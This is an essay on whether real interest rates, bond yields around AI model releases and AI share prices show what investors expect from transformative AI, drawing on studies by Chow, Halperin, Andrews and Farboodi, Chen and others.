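A high real rate can't show which outcome investors expect. With γ = 1, a rate of 5% could mean 2% growth with a 2% risk of extinction, or 4% growth with no risk.

A 30-year rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates investors expect. If they were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 10% after ten years, the 30-year rate at γ = 1 would be about 8.3%, the average of ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%.

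A mere chance of a boom or a catastrophe has much less effect. At a rate of 3%, investors pay about $41 for a bond that returns $100 in 30 years. If they thought there was a 10% chance that everyone would be dead by then, they would pay 10% less, or $37, and the yield would rise to only 3.4%. A 10% chance of unlimited wealth would have the same effect, because an extra $100 would be worth nothing to people who already had unlimited wealth. So long-term rates can indicate whether investors are confident that a boom is coming, but a 10% risk of extinction, the median estimate of AI researchers, would barely raise them.

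### Evidence that rates follow growth

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, by which they mean AI that either raises growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. Under the formula, 30% growth would mean a real interest rate of 31%, far above actual rates. In the online essay that became the paper, they concluded that either such AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come.

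They also checked whether, in practice, real rates rise with expected growth. For up to 89 countries, they compared 10-year real rates with professional forecasters' predictions of growth over the same ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth, although the periods in this comparison overlap heavily.

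Half a point is less than the formula predicts at γ = 1. If the same ratio held for much larger changes, a jump from 2% to 10% growth would raise real rates by about four points instead of eight, which would still be easy to notice. A bigger problem is that expected growth explains little of the variation in real rates, at most 27% and usually less than 10%. Small movements in rates are therefore poor evidence of what investors think about growth.

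The evidence on extinction is weaker because it concerns people's expectations about their own lifespans. Families in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and Americans who expect to die early save less. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may not apply to interest rates in a whole economy. The Cold War studies they describe on saving and the fear of nuclear war have conflicting results.

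The link between growth and rates can also fail if AI brings many new products. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra decade of health in 2050 has good reason to save for it, however rich they will be. Such products would also undermine Jones's ceiling on utility. Growth might also have no effect on rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Neither exception would stop the fear of extinction from raising rates.

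### What happened to bonds when new AI models came out

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when investors learn something new about it. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such movements around major AI model releases. The newest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

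They added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and repeated this with 15 days on each side. They compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates.

Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, though an MIT Sloan article on the study reverses this relationship. With a window of 15 days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which most economists would not consider statistically significant.

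The result is stronger for releases that looked like good news for AI progress. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases, and almost all of the fall in yields came around those. With the same correction, chance would produce a fall this large 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13 releases.

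Andrews and Farboodi found much the same pattern when they left out any single release or controlled for other economic news. But the falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. The researchers suggest that outside experts with early access to some models may have leaked news. It is odd, though, that such leaks would reach bond traders but have no clear effect on the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips AI companies use.

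### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

Every explanation of these falls under the formula is hard to accept. At γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, these effects would add up to 1.5 points less growth or a 2.9-point lower yearly chance of such an outcome.

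They accept that both totals are hard to believe. Investors would have had to start with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, and then lower that estimate sharply as AI improved faster than expected. A lower chance of an extreme outcome also can't be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS moved relative to each other. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative prices.

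Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss several readings in which investors expect AI to raise growth and yields still fall:

- **Bond buyers lose out.** AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less.
- **The rich save more.** The gains go to wealthy people, who save a large part of them, and some of those savings go into bonds.
- **Government debt becomes safer.** Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors accept a lower yield.

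They have some evidence against the last reading, because the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases, but they can't decide between the others.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release open models, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the number of releases is small. These opposite responses also mean that AI news as a whole may affect yields less than Andrews and Farboodi's result suggests.

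Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, a page of US Treasury data, puts the 30-year real yield at 2.61% in mid-December 2025, just below the highest value in its records up to then. The falls therefore can't all have been permanent unless something else was pushing yields up strongly. The study gives decent evidence that bond investors react to AI, but very little about what they expect from it.

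### Why low rates may not mean that investors expect little

The simplest objection to inferring expectations about AI from bond prices is that traders may know little about AI. Halperin replied to this in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). He thinks markets are good at predicting the future, and market prices don't reflect San Francisco's confidence that enormous changes will come soon.

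Anyone who recognizes that a bond is overpriced can also make money from it. A trader could borrow a 30-year bond, sell it for $41 and buy it back later. If the real rate rose from 3% to 5% soon afterwards, the bond would cost only $23 and the trader would keep $18. This gives well-informed people a strong reason to correct the price, but they also have to get the timing right. If rates took ten years to rise, the bond would become more expensive in the meantime because its payment was getting closer, and the trader might run out of money before rates rose.

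This reply mostly fails for extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet after everyone is dead. A trader who expects AI to kill everyone in 2040 profits only if other investors become frightened and push up interest rates early enough for the trader to spend the winnings. Borrowing money to spend now would work better, but banks require regular repayments and limit how much they lend.

A few well-informed people can't push real interest rates up very far. For rates to rise much, millions of ordinary savers would have to believe in the danger of extinction and save less. Some might save more instead, to have money for whatever could help their families survive. Low real rates are therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely.

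For a boom, the more serious objection is that g in the formula is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption, not GDP growth. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but bond buyers expect their consumption to fall by 1% a year. With γ = 1, the real interest rate would be 0%.

Caleb Maresca built a model along these lines, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints its summary. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But Maresca had earlier found, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), that rates rise before the AI arrives if the income from it goes to people according to their wealth. The effect of AI on interest rates therefore depends heavily on who would receive the gains, which nobody knows.

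Fear of losing a job has a similar effect, even if most people expect to do well. Take a worker with a 90% chance of earning 10% more next year and a 10% chance of losing half their income. Their income grows by 4% on average. With γ = 1, if that 4% rise were certain, they would want at least 5% interest to lend. Given the risk, they would lend at −0.8%, because savings would be so valuable if they lost half their income. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that this kind of saving could lower real rates for years, even if AI eventually raises growth. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain when rates fall, but the reasoning is sound.

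### Why fear could make AI shares expensive

Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than bonds as evidence of beliefs about AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom could raise or lower their prices. If dividends grow with the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate (r − g). At γ = 2, the interest rates in the table imply a price of 33 times the dividend at 2% growth (5% − 2% = 3%), but only 9 times at 10% growth (21% − 10% = 11%). Future dividends would be much larger with faster growth, but investors who expected to be rich would value them so much less that the share price would be lower.

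Shares in AI companies could also be expensive because they act as insurance, an idea that Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board explores in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). People buy fire insurance because it pays when they badly need money. AI shares might likewise pay well if AI takes their owners' jobs.

In Chen's example, a "singularity" suddenly raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 25% less than before. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, while those of other companies rise by 20%. At γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before.

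| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap because AI dividends are useless as insurance if nobody survives to collect them.

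The size of the effect is unreliable because, by the interest-rate formula, Chen's values imply a real rate of about 12% even without AI (4% for impatience plus 4 × 2% for growth), roughly four times actual rates. The paper is also an experiment in automated research, in which AI agents wrote everything after the preface. Chen says there that the paper's result about when households would want to block AI is wrong as stated, but the result about share prices doesn't depend on it.

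The mechanism is still plausible, so high prices for AI shares needn't reflect optimism. An investor who expects huge profits and a programmer who fears for their job may both buy the same shares. But the insurance would do little for most workers. Someone with $10,000 in AI shares would gain $22,000 if their value rose 3.2-fold, which is less than a typical American worker earns in a year.

### Why real yields have risen to about 3%

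On 20 August 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that this was the highest at any 30-year TIPS auction since October 2001, though the Treasury sold none between then and 2010. The other figures here come from Multpl and Halperin's interview.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
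| 15 December 2025 | 2.61% |
| 31 March 2026 | 2.75% |
| 20 August 2026 | 2.97% |

With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, the formula gives a rate of 3% for ordinary growth of 2% and no extinction risk. Current yields therefore look normal, but the very low yields of 2021 need explaining. Something other than beliefs about long-run growth moved the 30-year yield by more than three points in five years, nearly ten times as much as a 10% chance of extinction would move it.

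Inflation and the response to it are probably the main reason. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks raising interest rates to fight inflation, and Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. But investors don't seem to expect high inflation to last for decades. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) puts the ordinary 30-year yield at 5.17% this summer, only about 2.2 points above the real yield.

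**Expected growth** could have raised yields, but there is no sign that investors expect a boom. The 10-year real yield was 2.438% in July, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026). Together with the 30-year yield in August, this implies a real rate of about 3.2% for the last 20 of the 30 years. If investors were confident of 10% growth in that period, the formula would put that rate near 11%. Current yields fit the modest growth that economists forecast in surveys much better than Amodei's 10 to 15%. Halperin thinks yields are strong evidence against growth of 10% or more in the near future, but he doubts that anyone could use them to tell 5% growth from 3%.

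**Borrowing for data centres** raises interest rates because AI companies compete with everyone else for savings. Halperin mentions a single Meta bond of about $27 billion and says such borrowing is "probably" pushing up rates already, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. The borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres never earned back their cost, so it shows that the companies are optimistic but not that bond investors are. The effect should fade once the companies stop building.

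**Government debt** can raise yields even if nobody changes their mind about AI, because a government that borrows more has to attract more lenders. Comparing government bonds with the bonds of very safe companies can help distinguish this cause from others. Heavy government borrowing should raise yields mainly on government bonds, heavy borrowing by AI companies mainly on company bonds, and higher expected growth on both. An AI boom could also offset the effect of government debt by raising tax revenue and reducing the government's need to borrow.
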